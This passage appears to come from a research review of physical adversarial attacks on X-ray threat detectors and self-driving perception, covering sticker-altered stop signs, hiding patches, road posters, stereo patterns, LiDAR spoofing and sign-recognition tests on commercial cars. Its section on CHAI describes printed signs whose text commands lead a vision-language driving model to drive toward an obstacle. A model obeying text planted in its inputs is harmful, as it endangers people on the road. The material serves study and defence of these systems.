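Liu and colleagues' third approach was a separate network to detect signs of an attack in a scan. They trained it on a different attack, meshAdv, and tested it on X-Adv. It classified only 57 to 63 per cent of OPIXray images correctly, and they concluded that it failed to generalise.

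The paper's figures suggest that the network could detect the new attack better if its cut-off were moved. Its area under the ROC curve was 97 to 98 per cent, which means that it almost always gave an attacked scan a higher suspicion score than a clean one. An operator would need some examples of the attack to choose the right cut-off.

### What would differ in a container

Nobody appears to have published such a test, so what follows is inferred from the physics of cargo scanning and how cargo-screening networks work.

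The higher beam energy of cargo scanners would probably make small added objects less effective. Suppose an object lets through 37 per cent of the beam in a baggage scanner (μx = 1) and 90 per cent in a cargo scanner (μx = 0.1). Its outline would be much fainter in the cargo scan. Material colours are also less reliable in cargo scans, so the attacker would have to rely mainly on shape and thickness.

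A cargo container's size could help or hurt an attacker. A cabin bag covers about 0.2 square metres of a scan, while a 40-foot container seen from the side covers about 30, so the same object takes up a share of the image about 150 times smaller. A small object could hardly fool software that shrinks the whole scan, but much of this disadvantage disappears if the software works on full-resolution tiles. The attacker can also use larger objects, since a container has about a thousand times the volume of a cabin bag and he may control the whole load.

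Movement during the journey could spoil a careful arrangement, as even slight shifts did in the baggage test. But heavy clutter already lowers cargo networks' confidence scores, so a smaller drop may be enough for an attack to succeed.

An attack's effect also depends on what the network is built to do. Jaccard and colleagues' program gave each container the highest score among the many windows in its X-ray image, so an attack that created false detections elsewhere in the load would get the container opened. To fool the anomaly-detection models that CBP has planned, an attacker would have to make the load look ordinary, and adding oddly shaped objects might make it look more unusual. X-Adv's results on knife labels provide little evidence about either case.

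Researchers now have some of the data they would need to test attacks on cargo-screening networks. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) lists CargoX, a dataset that extends object detection to container scans.

The word "adversarial" in the X-ray literature can mislead readers into thinking that such tests already exist. In *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016), the "adversarial examples" are cars partly or completely hidden behind other goods. Smugglers do hide things this way, and it is a hard test of a cargo network, but nobody designed the arrangement around the network's weaknesses. Other researchers use the word for harmless objects that resemble weapons.

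### What has followed since 2023

No one appears to have independently replicated X-Adv or published an attack that improves on it. Hossain and colleagues still cite it as evidence that detectors are vulnerable, and they list adversarial changes among the unsolved problems with current detectors.

There also appears to be no published attack on scanners that take two views of each bag. X-Adv assumed a single view from above. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual-view X-ray Detection* that human inspectors typically use a vertical and a side view for difficult items. An object whose outline misleads a detector from above would have a different outline from the side, so the attacker would need one shape that works in both views. The attacker could calculate a shape using both views, but this should be harder than attacking a single view, unless the software analyses only one of them.

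Many checkpoints may already have the protection of a second X-ray view. *Delving into End-to-End Dual-View Prohibited Item Detection for Security Inspection System* (Jia, Ma and Chen, 2025) reports that dual-view machines now outnumber single-view ones.

Computed tomography should also make the attack harder, because it largely separates objects that would overlap in a flat image. An added object could still affect the network's output for the items around it, but no published test appears to have measured this.

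Newer screening systems, such as *STING-BEE* (2025) and *OneFocus* (2026), combine image analysis with language so that an officer can ask a question about a scan and get an answer in words. No attack on such a screening model appears to have been published, but general vision-language models have been attacked. *REVAL* (2025) reports that image changes designed with PGD on one such model also lowered the performance of others. The models were robust to ordinary image damage.

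*REVAL* also found that misleading text inside an image could cause severe errors. That result may not carry over to baggage, because ordinary printed text would be mostly invisible in an X-ray. The results for altered pixels also do not show that a smuggler could fool a screening network, since a smuggler cannot edit the scan directly.

### When the scanner changes

A detector can also lose accuracy without an attack when it processes images from a scanner it was not trained on. Scanners differ in beam energy, geometry, resolution and colours. The evidence on how much these differences matter is mixed.

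Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained detectors on baggage scans from one manufacturer's scanner and tested them on scans from another's. One set of scans was of cabin bags in a Smiths scanner, and the other came from a Nuctech scanner in a metro system. The table gives the average precision for guns and knives combined, on a scale of 0 to 100.

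| Detector | Nuctech scans, trained on Nuctech | Nuctech scans, trained on Smiths | Smiths scans, trained on Smiths | Smiths scans, trained on Nuctech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 86 | 85 | 88 | 91 |
| Mask R-CNN | 84 | 81 | 85 | 79 |
| RetinaNet | 86 | 83 | 81 | 76 |

Faster R-CNN's score barely fell in one direction and rose in the other. As the improvement indicates, the collections differ in more than the scanner, for example in how varied their knives and bags are. The other two detectors lost 3 to 6 points, and the largest drop on a single class was 8 points, for Mask R-CNN on knives.

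Faster R-CNN missed more threats on a third scanner. The researchers collected 200 scans with real threats and 200 with L-shaped metal objects that resemble guns but are harmless. The network had found nearly every threat in images from the scanners it was trained on, but on the new scanner it found 81 per cent after training on the Smiths images and 63.5 per cent after training on the Nuctech images.

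The look-alikes could not have caused these misses, because the real threats were in separate images. The new scanner is a likely cause, although the bags and weapons also differed.

The look-alikes caused false alarms. The Faster R-CNN model that found 81 per cent of the real threats raised false alarms on 11.5 per cent of the harmless bags. Gaus and colleagues highlight a false-alarm rate as low as 5 per cent, which came from a RetinaNet model that found only 40.5 per cent of the real threats.

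Using more of the scanner's data than the colour image may help a detector adapt to a different scanner. In *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection*, Bhowmik and Gaus (2021) report good transfer between scanners for a single class of object when the network used the colour image together with the high-energy image, the low-energy image and the estimated atomic number.

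Other tests gave less favourable results. *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection* (Tao, Li and Wang, 2022) presented 14,219 images of ten kinds of everyday objects, taken on three X-ray machines. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) used these images to compare detectors trained on one machine's scans and tested on another's. An ordinary Faster R-CNN averaged 40.19 mAP over the six possible pairings and scored 30.94 on the worst.

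They then also trained the detector on unlabelled scans from the new machine, and the average rose to 56.4. Average precision on knives rose from 16.5 to 41.37. They give no result for training and testing on the same machine, so the total loss from switching machines is unknown. The gain suggests that differences between the machines caused a good part of that loss, but the method also included stronger training on the original images.

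Heidari and colleagues note that people cannot easily see these differences between machines. An agency could therefore see normal-looking images from a new scanner while its detector misses more threats. Testing the new machine with known objects would reveal the drop in detection, because it affects ordinary bags and not only those an attacker has prepared. Gaus and colleagues point out that parcel and cargo scanning use very different equipment, so the gap between baggage and cargo is wider still.

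## Which attacks on driving perception have been shown?

A camera records colour and texture, so an attacker can mislead a self-driving car with ink and paint, which barely show up in an X-ray scan. Researchers have made driving networks misclassify signs, miss vehicles, detect vehicles that do not exist and misjudge distances. They have also attacked LiDAR and the language models that some experimental cars use to choose an action. Most of these studies measured a network's output on single images, and far fewer tested a complete vehicle.

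### Stop signs with stickers

In the best-known attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a network classified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The stickers looked like graffiti, so most people would not find them suspicious. The attack was white-box and targeted two networks the researchers had built themselves.

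The researchers photographed the sign from various distances and angles, then filmed it from a car driving towards it. One network gave the attacker's chosen label in 100 per cent of the photographs and 84.8 per cent of the video frames. The attack on the other network succeeded in 80 per cent of the photographs and 87.5 per cent of the frames. On ordinary test signs, the first network was right 91 per cent of the time and the second 95.7 per cent.

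Both networks were classifiers that received an image already cropped to the sign. A car's software has to find the sign first, and Eykholt and colleagues cite another team's experiments in which altered signs failed to fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt's team later extended its own method to a YOLO detector. The stop sign experiment showed that an attack can still work when it is printed and filmed in daylight by a moving camera, but it is weak evidence about the software in a car today.

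### Patches that hide objects

More recent work targets detectors directly. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present AdvAD, a hiding attack that uses a printed patch on a vehicle or person. They designed one patch against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping it would exploit weaknesses that other detectors share. They then tested it on both detectors and on SSD, which they had not used to design the patch.

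In the digital tests, software pasted the patch onto objects in ordinary photographs. Any patch hides part of an object, so the researchers also tested plain patches as a control. The table gives mAP on the MS-COCO dataset.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| Earlier attack, designed on YOLOv5 only | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
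| AdvAD | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

Only the SSD results show how AdvAD performs on an unknown network. On SSD, mAP was 25 points lower with AdvAD than with a grey patch, 20 points lower than with a white patch, and about 5 points lower than with the earlier attack. The paper also credits a technique that adjusts each detector's weight during the design, but leaving this out changed mAP by less than half a point on every detector.

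The patches also caused false bounding boxes in simulated street scenes, so missed objects may account for only part of the drop in mAP. In the digital tests, every targeted object carried a patch, whereas a real attacker might alter a single lorry.

The evidence from physical tests is much more limited. The researchers printed patches and photographed them on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors. They write that AdvAD "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in these tests, but they show only example pictures and give no count of successes and failures.

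### Ghost vehicles on the road

An appearing attack needs only a place within the camera's view, whereas hiding a vehicle usually requires altering that vehicle. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an appearing attack called AdvRoad, which uses posters that lie flat on the road and look like its surface. It targets 3D detectors, which estimate where an object is in metres as well as where it appears in the image.

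The researchers tested three detectors, each with two different image-processing networks, ResNet50 and Swin. The driving scenes came from nuScenes, a public collection recorded with six cameras around a car. The researchers used software to insert posters measuring 2 by 4 metres into these scenes, 7 to 10 metres from the car, and made 2,000 attempts per detector. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table gives the percentage of successes.

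| Detector | No poster | Flat picture of a real vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5 | 30.4 | 62.6 |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2 | 25.7 | 60.2 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 |

A flat picture of a vehicle did almost as well as AdvRoad on one detector, and making one requires no knowledge of the network. However, drivers would notice the picture more easily.

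The results in the AdvRoad column assume a strong attacker, with full access to each detector and a poster adapted to the particular scene. Without that adaptation, the attack's success rate on the first detector fell from 62.6 to 23.4 per cent. AdvRoad also counted ghost vehicles with a confidence as low as 0.1, many of which a stricter threshold might discard.

An earlier poster by some of the same researchers fooled BEVDet in 91 per cent of attempts, but it had a bold abstract pattern. It fooled detectors less than 2 per cent of the time after they were briefly retrained on images containing it. AdvRoad still succeeded in about 20 per cent of attempts after similar retraining, because it can produce many different posters.

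For the physical test, Wang and colleagues mounted a camera on their own test platform, trained a detector for it and printed a poster on banner fabric. The detector detected a ghost vehicle in 49.4 per cent of images in sunlight, 28.3 per cent in shade and 19.5 per cent indoors. The rate was 40.2 per cent with a wrinkled poster and 43.8 per cent with a partly covered one. Over all five conditions, the attack worked in 500 of 1,378 images, or 36 per cent.

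The researchers describe an error rate above 40 per cent as catastrophic for a driving system. But a car at 50 km/h goes from 10 metres to 7 metres from the poster in about 0.2 seconds, or six to seven frames at 30 frames a second. A tracker that waits for several consistent detections might never act on the ghost, although it would have more time in a slower car. On a second set of driving scenes, the attack worked best at 9 to 10 metres and weakened farther away.

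### Stripes that change the distance

A car can also detect an object and get its distance wrong. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted:

Z = f·B / d

Here Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.5 metres, the back of a lorry 20 metres away shifts by 25 pixels.

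Repeating patterns make this matching ambiguous. If the lorry has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, a shift of 20 or 30 pixels lines them up just as well as the correct shift of 25. The software may then place the lorry at 25 metres, which would make the car brake too late, or at 16.7 metres, which could make it brake needlessly.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test on real equipment in which a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A test car's perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks, so an attacker may not need to know which one a car uses.

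The University of Florida gives no success rates. The team will present its paper in November 2026. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same problem without an attacker. Her team has changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and has also modified the neural networks.

Earlier studies used similar effects to hide objects. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that striped patches misled two stereo networks and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. Repeated textures from previous work had succeeded in digital tests but performed poorly as physical patches. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage that makes an object blend into its background in the distance estimates. In a complete perception software system, the camouflage led to missed obstacles and faulty planned paths.

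### Camouflage against several cameras

Many driving systems combine images from cameras around the car into a single overhead map, called a bird's-eye view (BEV). A small patch on another vehicle may be visible to only one of these cameras, or only from some directions. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, therefore covered a whole car with an adversarial pattern.

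Researchers designed the pattern in a driving simulator with full access to one detector, BEVFormer-base. The attack is meant to disturb the area around the car in a map that several kinds of driving software use, rather than one detector's final scores. In simulation, average precision for the car fell from 61.8 to 19.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, while an earlier attack with small patches lowered it only to 60.1. The new pattern also worked on other detectors, though less consistently. On BEVFormer-tiny, average precision fell only from 51.4 to 38.1.

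The researchers then printed the pattern, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car with six cameras. They compared the pattern with an older camouflage designed to fool ordinary, single-image detectors. The table shows how often a detector that had found the car in normal paint missed it in camouflage.

| Detector | Older camouflage | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base, used in the design | 30.0% | 49.6% |
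| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The average for the three detectors not used in the design is 51.2 per cent. This is some of the best physical evidence for a transfer attack on driving perception, because it involves a real car and detectors of a different type. But a box with an IoU below 0.5 counted as a miss, so the figure may include cases where the detector found the car but placed the box slightly off. A planner might still avoid the car in those cases.

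The effect also varied greatly with position. In simulation, BEVFormer-base scored 64.1 on the camouflaged car from one angle at 15 metres, slightly above its overall score for normal paint. It scored 0.1 from the same angle at 40 metres. Each score comes from only 40 images.

Lyu and colleagues also retrained the detectors on images of the camouflaged car. BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely, to 61.5, but BEVFormer-small reached only 47.9, compared with 72.1 for normal paint. They tested the retrained detectors against the same camouflage, so the results don't show how well the detectors would handle a new one.

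### False reflections in LiDAR

An attacker can interfere with a LiDAR sensor's laser pulses. If a device beside the road sends pulses at the right moments, the sensor records points where nothing exists. Interference can also make real points disappear. Tricks that affect only colour in a camera image do not work on LiDAR.

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates both kinds of attack, describes an attacker who relies on public information about how the sensor scans its surroundings and needs no access to the car's network. In earlier experiments, researchers injected thousands of points per scan, enough to form shapes that resemble objects. The attacker still needs special equipment near the car and must match the pulses to the sensor's timing.

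Removing an object from the LiDAR data can cause a crash only if the error spreads through the car's software. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, the attack must continue with few gaps while the hidden object is close and moving, and the software must give LiDAR more weight than the other sensors. If the software gives the cameras enough weight, the car may still detect the object.

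Other attacks affect the car's estimate of its own position. Many vehicles compare successive LiDAR scans to work out how far they have moved, as part of a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). False points can shift that estimate until the car drifts out of its lane. Earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where real walls and corners give the software plenty to compare. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report much better success in such places with false points that change over time. They also developed a defence that checks the LiDAR estimate against the car's motion sensors, which a laser cannot influence.

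An attacker may be able to fool LiDAR with a mirror instead of a laser. A mirror can send a LiDAR pulse off to one side, so the sensor either receives no reflection from the mirror or records an object in the wrong place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors both to remove objects from the LiDAR data and to add them.

### Why a second sensor may not help

Carmakers often combine cameras and LiDAR, a technique called sensor fusion. Suppose each sensor misses 10 per cent of obstacles and their errors are independent. Software that reports an obstacle whenever either sensor finds it will miss only 1 per cent.

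A camera and lidar used together can still fail if one object misleads both. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D-printed object designed to do this. Paint changes the camera image but has much less effect on the shape that lidar measures. Changing the object's shape affects both sensors, because it alters the outline and shading in the camera image as well as where the laser points land. Combining the sensors' results cannot recover information that neither provides. If each sensor missed such an object 90 per cent of the time, both would miss it at least 80 per cent of the time, even if their errors were unrelated.

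Cao and colleagues printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR. They report that the attack worked from different vehicle positions and transferred between fusion algorithms. A third sensor, such as radar, could help if it can detect the object, but plastic reflects radar weakly.

Developers could instead require both sensors to agree before the car reacts. An attacker would then have to fool both to create a ghost vehicle, but fooling either one would be enough to hide a real obstacle. If the car reacts to either sensor alone, the reverse is true. Real fusion software usually weighs the evidence in more complicated ways, but developers still have to choose how the car responds when the sensors disagree.

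Some defences treat a LiDAR object that is missing from the camera image as a sign of spoofing, on the assumption that such disagreements are rare. *Seeing is Deceiving* argues that the reflections used in the mirror attack undermine this assumption, because they can produce a plausible LiDAR object that does not appear in the camera image.

### Text that becomes an instruction

Some experimental cars use a vision-language model to interpret camera images and choose an action. These models can read signs, so an attacker can try to use a sign to give them orders. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with short commands on DriveLM, a research system in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about the scene and then chooses what the car should do.

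The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker has no access to the model's weights. He can send it images and see its answers, and he knows the general instructions its developers gave it. The researchers used the model's answers to choose the wording and colours of the signs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, DriveLM chose the attacker's action in 81.8 per cent of cases on the images used to design the attack. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the figure was 54.7 per cent.

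The researchers also tried the signs on new images, then printed some and tested them with a small robotic vehicle. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's action.

| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
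| Robot, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign to the side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the new driving images even without a sign, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think the attack worked better on GPT-4o because it is better at reading text. If so, making a model better at reading could make it easier to attack this way.

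This attack differs from misclassification because the model may describe the scene correctly and still choose a dangerous action. In one DriveLM example, people were crossing the road and the model correctly chose to brake. When the researchers added a sign, it chose to turn left, although it still identified the pedestrians and the other vehicles. On the robot, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and output a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then interpreted the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

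The model has the right information but gives the sign too much authority, so neither a more accurate detector nor a LiDAR that confirmed the pedestrians' position would solve this problem. The model can't ignore all text, because road workers and temporary signs sometimes give instructions that a car must follow.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* makes the result sound more advanced than it is. The DriveLM tests used photographs with signs added digitally, and the physical tests used a small robot. The attack also requires a language model that influences the car's actions, and the classical chain of detector, tracker and planner does not include one. Both models tested were general-purpose, and models that are newer or trained for driving may respond differently.

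### What simulators and small robots leave out

Simulators let researchers test dangerous situations safely, but simulated images differ from real ones. BEVFormer-base, trained on real driving images, scored 30.9 on the ordinary car in Lyu and colleagues' simulator. After extra training on 500 simulated samples, it scored 61.8. A detector that performs poorly on simulated images even without an attack may also respond differently to an attack on a real road. A simulator can also leave out inaccurate print colours, changing light and the way a pattern stretches over a car's bodywork.

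Experiments on small robots use real printing and real cameras, but they make some things easier for the attacker. A sheet of paper 30 centimetres wide, seen from 1 metre away, fills as much of the camera's view as a 6-metre banner seen from 20 metres. A robot also moves slowly, so the sheet can stay in view for longer. An attack on a car at 50 km/h would have to work at a greater distance and keep working as the view changes.

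Full-size physical tests avoid some of these problems, but the tests of AdvRoad and the camouflaged Audi still used research detectors on the researchers' own camera platforms. Neither test included a carmaker's software, which has its own tracking and planning.

### What each attack demands

The attacks require different kinds of access, and the physical evidence for them varies.

| Attack | What the attacker must place | Knowledge used | Physical result |
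|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | Stickers on the sign | Full access to the network | Worked in 85 to 88% of frames from a moving car |
| AdvAD | Patch on the object to hide | Two substitute detectors | Example pictures only |
| AdvRoad | Large poster on the road | Full access to the detector | Worked in 36% of images |
| Repeating pattern | Pattern on an object, printed or projected | How stereo matching works | Vehicle appeared too close; no rate given |
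| Car camouflage | Covering for a whole car | One substitute detector and a 3D model of the car | 42 to 64% of detections lost |
| LiDAR spoofing | Laser equipment near the road | The sensor's scan pattern | Thousands of false points per scan |
| Object against both sensors | Printed object in the car's path | Fusion software | Attack survived printing and recording by both sensors |
| CHAI | Printed sign | Queries to the model and its general instructions | Worked in 42 to 93% of tests with a small robot |

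The sign is the cheapest to place, but it works only if a language model helps choose the car's action. Bystanders could read it, although signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. A road poster doesn't require access to anyone's vehicle, but it covers about 8 square metres and would have to stay flat and clean under traffic. LiDAR spoofing needs the most specialised equipment, but it can be done without leaving an altered object for investigators to find.

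An attacker who camouflages his own car risks having others hit it, and to hide someone else's car he has to alter it without the owner noticing. The attack is therefore better suited to staging a collision with a parked vehicle than to harming a stranger in moving traffic.

Attackers often find it harder to learn about the target than to get the materials. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on the visual perception of robots and vehicles. Of these, 20 are white-box, so an attacker could not carry them out as described on a commercial car without first obtaining its network.

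## Do these attacks work on complete vehicles?

Adversarial attacks work on complete vehicles far less often than on the networks inside them, although a few have worked every time researchers tried them. A car's camera captures a sign in many successive images, and the car's tracker, planner and controller can correct a detector's error before it affects the brakes or steering. Researchers testing a complete vehicle therefore have to measure whether it displays the right sign, stops in time or stays in its lane, not just how many images the detector gets wrong.

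### The dispute over stop signs

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that altered signs posed little danger to self-driving cars because a pattern that fools a detector at one distance usually fails at others. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool a YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The prints were small, so these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

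| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step gradient attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, a slower optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. When the researchers used the one-step method to design signs to fool a classifier, however, the YOLO detector found 47 per cent of them at 0.5 metres and only 7 per cent at 1.5 metres. They suggested that the patterns on these signs were coarser and therefore easier to see from farther away.

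Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln MKZ with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. They concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would be enough for the car to recognise the sign.

Their attacks were a weak test of this claim because the team designed each pattern for a single view of the sign. Averaging over many views, as Athalye and colleagues did, addresses this problem. Lu's team left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works in most viewing conditions. In October 2017, the team reported that the stickered stop signs from Eykholt's team did not fool two standard detectors, and wrote that there was "currently no evidence that such patterns exist" (*Standard detectors aren't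 (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017)).

Two months later, members of the group produced such evidence themselves by making physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though this took large changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). In 2018, Eykholt's team made a YOLO detector miss a stickered stop sign in 63.5 per cent of outdoor video frames taken from up to 9 metres away (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*). *ShapeShifter* achieved a similar effect on Faster R-CNN, using a stop sign that a person would probably notice had been altered but still recognise.

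These results refuted the claim that altered signs cannot fool detectors, but not the argument about voting. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), for example, defines an attack's success rate as the share of video frames in which it fools the detector. If an attack succeeds in 60 per cent of frames, the detector is still right in the other 40 per cent, and the car's behaviour depends on when those correct detections occur.

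### Speed signs that fooled a car on sale

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman describe what they believe was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They had no access to the car's network, so they designed altered speed-limit signs using their own classifier. They screened about 1,500 designs on a different classifier and printed a small selection of the most promising.

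On a test track in Israel's Negev desert, researchers drove past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded what the car's system reported. About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the system, and did so on almost every lap. Some altered signs can therefore fool a moving car even as its view of them changes.

The 40 per cent figure applies only to designs that had passed the screening, so it is not the chance that a new design will work. The successes also included signs that made the system freeze for about a minute. If the system ignored a sign, Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, although someone trying to hide a speed limit would consider it a success. They did not measure whether the car changed its speed.

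There is some evidence that an attack can change a production car's path. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, cites experiments in which Tesla's Autopilot followed false lane markings into the path of oncoming traffic. The network's output helped steer the car in those experiments, whereas many sign-recognition systems mainly inform the driver.

### Thirty tests on four cars

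A test on one car cannot show whether an attack works on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, by agreement with the manufacturers, do not say which four they tested. They call the cars C1 to C4.

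C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack. The team chose three published attacks that had already worked on networks other than the ones used to design them. They designed each attack on two substitute networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, giving 30 combinations of function, attack and network. They tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, at the site's speed limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

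An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Only two of the 30 combinations ever succeeded, both against C2's recognition of stop signs, and each did so in all three runs.

| Attack | Success on other networks, as first published | Success on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 10% |
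| FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

FTE had the best published transfer rate but failed on every car tested, even though its original paper had reported success on one unnamed commercial model. A high transfer rate between research networks is therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack will work on a particular car.

The team had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code was not public, but poor copies are unlikely to explain the low rate. When they repeated the original tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE performed within 3 percentage points of the published results, and their version of SIB did better.

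Comparing the averages of 51.6 and 6.67 per cent still needs care, because the original papers counted individual video frames, while the car test counted whole approaches to a sign. An attack can therefore succeed on most frames and fail on every approach.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate for any one combination. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs in one case out of eight, and fail in all three just as often. The overall finding is more reliable because it rests on 84 failures in 90 runs.

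Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, whereas they tested only one model from each of four. Even two functions of the same car can respond differently, as C2 shows.

### Cars that remember a sign

The team suggests that one reason for the low success rate is a design it calls spatial memorization. Once the car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign and its location until it has driven past. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about 3 seconds if the detector stops finding it.

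To test for this memory, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every trial, but C1 never did.

A speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so these cars displayed it only once they were about halfway past the sign. C2 displayed a stop sign as soon as it recognised it and kept showing it until the car had passed the sign. An attacker needs to fool such a car only once to make it report a false sign, but has to fool the detector throughout the approach to hide a real one, because a second of correct detection can be enough for the car to store the sign.

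### What memory does to the odds

Suppose a car has n separate moments at which it could recognise a sign, and an attack fools the detector with probability p at each of them. If the moments are independent, then

P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The hiding attack must succeed at all n consecutive moments, while the appearing attack needs to succeed at only one. The results for ten moments are:

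| Success at each moment | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

An attack that fools half of all frames would almost always make a car with this kind of memory detect a false sign, but would almost never hide a real one from it.

Real frames are not independent, because two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same sign in nearly the same light. An attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If the outcomes at all ten moments always agreed, hiding a sign and creating one would each succeed with probability p. If the moments formed two independent groups of five and the outcomes within each group always agreed, an attack with p = 0.5 would hide a sign 25 per cent of the time and create one 75 per cent of the time. Correlation brings the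 two success rates closer together, but it can't make hiding a sign easier than creating one at the same p, because an attack that works at every moment also works at least once.

Success also changes with distance. To hide a sign from a car with this memory, an attack must fool the detector throughout the approach, so it cannot succeed more often than it does at the distance where it works least well, whether or not the frames are correlated. RP2, tested on the network it was designed for, fooled the detector in 56.8 per cent of frames on average between 0 and 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent between 5 and 10 metres. It therefore cannot hide the sign from such a car on more than about 10 per cent of approaches.

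Wang, Xie and colleagues build distance and speed into their own measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/kvt)

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/kvt)

Here d is the distance from which the network can detect the sign. This distance is divided into k equal stretches, and fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack fools the network. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time for which the car must detect a sign to remember it. The car has d/(vt) chances to remember the sign, which corresponds to n in the simpler formula. The team considers 2 to 5 chances realistic at normal speeds. With five chances and every fᵢ at 50 per cent, SysHA is 3.1 per cent and SysAA is 96.9 per cent.

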